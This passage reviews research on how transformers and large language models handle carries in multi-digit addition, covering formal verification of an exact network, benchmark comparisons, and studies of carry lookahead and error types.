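The constructed network looks up each answer correctly, with the right answer ahead of the wrong one by a score of R. It also has an attention head that adds a small amount to the wrong answer's score:

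4Rk / (eᶜ + n).

Here n is the number of earlier tokens, k is how many of them record an input to the calculation, and c controls how much attention goes to a dummy token at the start. If the longest test has M tokens, setting eᶜ = 3M + 5 keeps the added amount below R on every test, because k can't exceed n. On a long enough calculation, the added amount exceeds R and the network gives a wrong answer. The same network never errs when its only input is the current view.

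This is much like the extra gate in the sum checker, except that the hidden fault depends on length instead of a pattern.

### What the guarantee assumes

Mohsenvand proved the theorems in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each logical step. The proofs assume that a correct calculation in the runtime only produces views on the list, and that the pencil-and-paper methods the runtime follows give the right answers. They don't cover the actual code, but the runtime checks at every step that the view is on the list, and Mohsenvand also tested this on 1,000 random problems for each procedure.

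The runtime also does much of the work. It lines up the digits and moves from column to column, steps that many of the transformers tested on longer numbers got wrong. It also keeps the carry on the grid, so the network needs no memory. The network itself has learned a table of 2,446 entries, and the guarantee does not cover whether it could add without the grid.

The theorem about views assumes exact arithmetic, but hardware rounds, so Mohsenvand measured the correct output's lead over the next-highest score on each view. The smallest lead was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry (the units column of 555+446). Rounding can't change any answer unless it shifts a score by at least 1.51. Processing several views at once shifted scores by at most 1.09 in the combinations tried. Stronger compression is riskier. In an earlier version of the network, storing each weight in 4 bits turned one lead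 of 9.4 into a deficit of 8.9. The check therefore has to be repeated on each new device, though by default the software repeats it only for the tenth of the views with the smallest leads.

Finite checks can also work on networks that take in a whole problem at once, if the network passes on only discrete values. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a layer to answer questions about family relations, such as whether one person is another's ancestor. The layer compares whole-number counts and passes on only the yes-or-no results, so a finite table can describe its behavior. Two checks on the weights proved 23 trained layers correct for any number of statements, as long as the relations contain no cycles and the language model that supplies the statements reads them correctly.

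### The 220-problem comparison

Mohsenvand also compared Sketchpad with ten language models on 220 problems, 20 at each length. The sums had 10 to 1,000 digits, and the multiplication problems used numbers of 2 to 20 digits. The table shows how many problems some of the systems solved correctly.

| System | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | Products of 20-digit numbers | All 220 |
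|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

The score alone is weak evidence that Sketchpad is exact, because a system that gets 220 problems right could still have an error rate of 1.4 percent. Mohsenvand notes that a gap of a few problems between two models is within sampling variation. The check of all 2,446 views distinguishes Sketchpad from GPT-6.1 Sol.

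The errors of the two best language models would be hard to notice in use. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer well within the token limit, and their wrong sums differed from the right ones in 1 to 637 digits. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 failures were easier to spot because it ran out of tokens.

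## Large language models adding without tools

A large language model learns to add from whatever sums occur in its training text. Outsiders rarely know how many long carry chains that text contains, and they can seldom afford to retrain the model on data with more of them, so undersampling is much harder to test than in a small adder. Tokenization is a further complication, because Llama 3 encodes 147 as one token while Mistral-7B encodes it as three. A model that has to answer without a calculator or written steps also produces the leading digit first, so it must compute the carries in advance.

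### One-digit lookahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that language models use only the next column to the right to predict a carry, and that they guess between the two possible values when that column leaves the carry uncertain.

In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens digits are enough to determine the carry into the hundreds. They sum to 4 + 9 = 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units digits are, and the leading digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits sum to 9, so the leading digit is 4 if the units produce a carry and 3 if they don't. A model that predicts the carry from the tens digits alone can't determine which is correct.

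To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds. The table shows how often three models that read one digit per token got the leading digit right.

| Kind of sum | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | yes | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | yes | 100% | 96% | 99% |
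| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | yes | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Carry passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | no | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | no | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors are concentrated where the hypothesis predicts, but the models score higher on the last two kinds than it allows. A model that uses only the tens digits can't tell these two kinds apart, so its scores on them can add up to at most 100 percent, however often it guesses a carry. Mistral-7B's scores add up to 148 percent and Gemma-2-9B's to 174 percent, so both models must be using some information from the units digits.

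Accuracy on random sums supports the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues predict 97.4 percent accuracy on the leading digit, but they treat all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 occurs 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction to 95 percent. A model that always guessed no carry in those cases, the more likely outcome, would still get only 95.5 percent. On 5,000 sums, Gemma-2-9B got 98.8 percent, Mistral-7B 94.0 and Gemma-2-2B 92.2.

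### More than two operands

Carries become harder to predict as the number of operands grows, because the incoming carry can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28. The carry from the units can be anywhere from 0 to 3, so the carry into the hundreds is 2 or 3, and the leading digit is 8 or 9. With four operands, a digit sum ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the outgoing carry uncertain.

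| Operands | Largest carry from the units | Predicted accuracy on the leading digit | The same guessing rule with random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 3 | 2 | 92.8% | 90% |
| 4 | 3 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 5 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 7 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 55.5% | 55% |

Baeumel and colleagues found that the accuracy of Mistral-7B and the Gemma models closely matched their predictions as the number of operands grew, but fell below them for sums with eight or more. They suspect that the models were trained on few sums that long, which would make this a case of undersampling.

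A model with one-column lookahead could do much better than the prediction, which they call an upper bound, by guessing well. With four random operands, a column total ending in 9 receives a carry of at least 1 about 93 percent of the time, and one ending in 7 hardly ever receives the 3 it needs to reach the next ten. A model that always chose the likelier value would get about 95 percent of leading digits right. The close match is therefore evidence of limited lookahead only if the models also guess badly.

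### Signals inside the models

Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations as they wrote the hundreds digit. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2, the probes recovered the answer's units digit less than 24 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. They take this to mean that the models ignore the units at that point. But the units affect the hundreds digit only through a carry, and the answer's units digit doesn't show whether there was one. A 2 in the units can come from a total of 2, which produces no carry, or from 12, which does. A probe for the carry itself would have been a better test.

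An intervention on Gemma-2-9B gives stronger evidence for part of the hypothesis. Earlier work had identified a group of neurons involved in writing the tens digit. While the model worked on 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced these neurons' signals with those from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Across 200 such replacements, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up rose by 48.8. The neurons therefore contain information about the next column. The experiment doesn't rule out that another part of the model uses columns beyond that one, and the scores in the first table suggest that some part does in both Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

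Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got every leading digit right on both hard kinds of sum in the first table. Its errors appeared in six-digit sums, where the carry has to cross from one token to another. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, a carry starts in the tens, passes through the hundreds and changes the thousands digit, which is in the token the model writes first. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums like this. Llama-3-70B got it right in 48 percent of them, compared with 67 percent when the carry started in the hundreds and 79 percent when there was no carry. Llama-3-70B was also unreliable on the other digits, so carries can't be its only problem.

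### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation. They studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and propose that the model estimates the carry from all the lower columns at once, but imprecisely. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the digit totals of the columns to the right, nearest first, the quantity it estimates is

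Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in the model's estimate of Φ makes the carry wrong only when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found that Φ varied smoothly across the model's internal signals and that errors clustered where Φ was near a whole number.

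For 147 + 255, Φ is 1.02, so this account also predicts errors there. It explains why the models in the first table did better than guessing, and it fits the wrong answers that Baeumel and colleagues describe. When a model writes 3 as the first digit of 246 + 155 = 401, it tends to continue to 391. One-digit lookahead would give 301, since the units clearly send a carry to the tens. A model that starts 256 + 142 = 398 with a 4 tends to write 400 instead of 498. The models seem to roughly estimate the size of the whole answer.

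The two accounts make different predictions for pairs such as 147 + 251 and 149 + 249. Both sums equal 398, and Φ is 0.98 for the hundreds digit of each, so they should be equally hard if the model relies on a noisy estimate. With one-digit lookahead, only 147 + 251 is hard, because the tens digits in 149 + 249 total 8 and can't produce a carry even with a carry from the units.

The five kinds of sum allow a rough version of this test. Of the 100 sums whose only carry came from the units, about 20 had tens digits totalling 8, if their digits were otherwise random. This puts Φ in nearly the same range as in the last row of the table. At its error rate for that row, Mistral-7B should have missed about six of these sums, but it missed none, so its difficulty seems to come from sum-to-nine columns. Gemma-2-2B missed four of its 100, about the number expected from noise. Mistral-7B may classify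 the next column correctly and then use a weak signal from further right to decide the uncertain cases. In that case, it performs part of the carry step correctly but often fails at the rest.

### Shifted operands and close carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested several commercial models on longer numbers. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 percent as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short program. It still made errors when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

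They looked for two kinds of mistake:

- A misaligned answer begins with the digits one would get after shifting one operand. For 555555 + 123456, shifting the first number by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. At least six leading digits must match, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.
- In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right has a total at the edge of producing a carry. The digit is one too high when that total is 9, or one too low when it is 10. An answer to 11 + 19 that starts with 2 is an example.

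Column totals here include the incoming carry. Close carries and misaligned operands together account for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were mostly misaligned operands.

Bie and colleagues trace part of misalignment, a type of position error, to how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits a number from the left into groups of three digits, with one or two left over unless the length is a multiple of three. It was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which also seem to use three-digit groups, most often shifted an operand by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma 3 appear to read digits singly and typically shifted an operand by one place. These single-digit models made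 more alignment errors overall, so multi-digit tokens are not the root cause, though leftover digits may make an existing difficulty worse.

Close carries look more like a weakness in the carry computation. If off-by-one slips were unrelated to the next column, only about one in ten would meet the definition by chance, but Bie and colleagues found these combinations far more often than any others. They suggest that a model gets each close carry wrong independently with the same probability, much like the independent slips considered for long reverse addition. About a fifth of columns produce a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has around 15. To test the suggestion, Bie and colleagues took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got right before its first error. The counts for Gemma 3 27B were close to what independent errors would produce. Some of the other models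 fit less well, and several of them made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

This pattern suggests sporadic errors, but it doesn't rule out that the model can follow carries only a short way, because the 10,000 sums should include only about two with a carry through five or more sum-to-nine columns. The definition of a close carry also mixes two cases. Slightly more than half of close carries involve a sum-to-nine column. In the others, the digits sum to 8 with an incoming carry or to 10 without one, so the column's own digits determine whether it passes on a carry. One-digit lookahead predicts errors only in the first group, while a noisy estimate predicts them in both. Counting the two groups separately would help to decide between these explanations.

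### Newer models and written steps

Newer models have superseded all of these. In Mohsenvand's comparison from October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 of 220 problems right, but it could reason at length before answering, so the result doesn't show how well it adds without reasoning first. Nobody has sorted the remaining errors into shifted operands and wrong carries. When open-weight models in the same comparison failed, it was mostly because they ran out of tokens, which is neither kind of mistake. Gemma 4 31B was an exception, since 46 of its 64 errors were wrong answers in completed replies.

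The open models for which recent figures exist still add poorly when they answer directly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an older model, with its reasoning mode turned off, and the model got 26 percent of random 35-digit sums right. Asking it to write out its reasoning lowered that to 14 percent.

Written steps can also hide a false carry rule. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three checkpoints on sums built around particular carry patterns. The checkpoints got 96.8 to 100 percent right when a carry passed through every digit, but 65.6 to 73.8 percent when the digits suggested a long chain of carries that did not occur. A model that adds a carry whenever such digits appear would produce these results.

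### An adder written into the weights

Small transformers trained from scratch to add can resolve long carries. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) gives more direct evidence that language models can too. An AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In all ten sessions, the modified model got all 3,000 test sums right, with operands of 1 to 30 digits, although the agent could practise only on sums of up to 12 digits. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the larger model on the same practice material, its accuracy fell as the numbers grew.

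Ordinary training's failure on long sums therefore doesn't show that such a model can't implement a better method of addition. Other training data might have worked, since the training examples stopped at 12 digits and fine-tuning changes only part of what the model has learned.

The written adders are not exact either. According to the agent's own reports, they can fail when 5 to 8 consecutive columns, depending on the session, have digits that sum to nine. If the operands are random, 3,000 sums of these lengths include an average of about 0.3 sums with a run of five or more such columns, so a perfect score was likely despite this limit.
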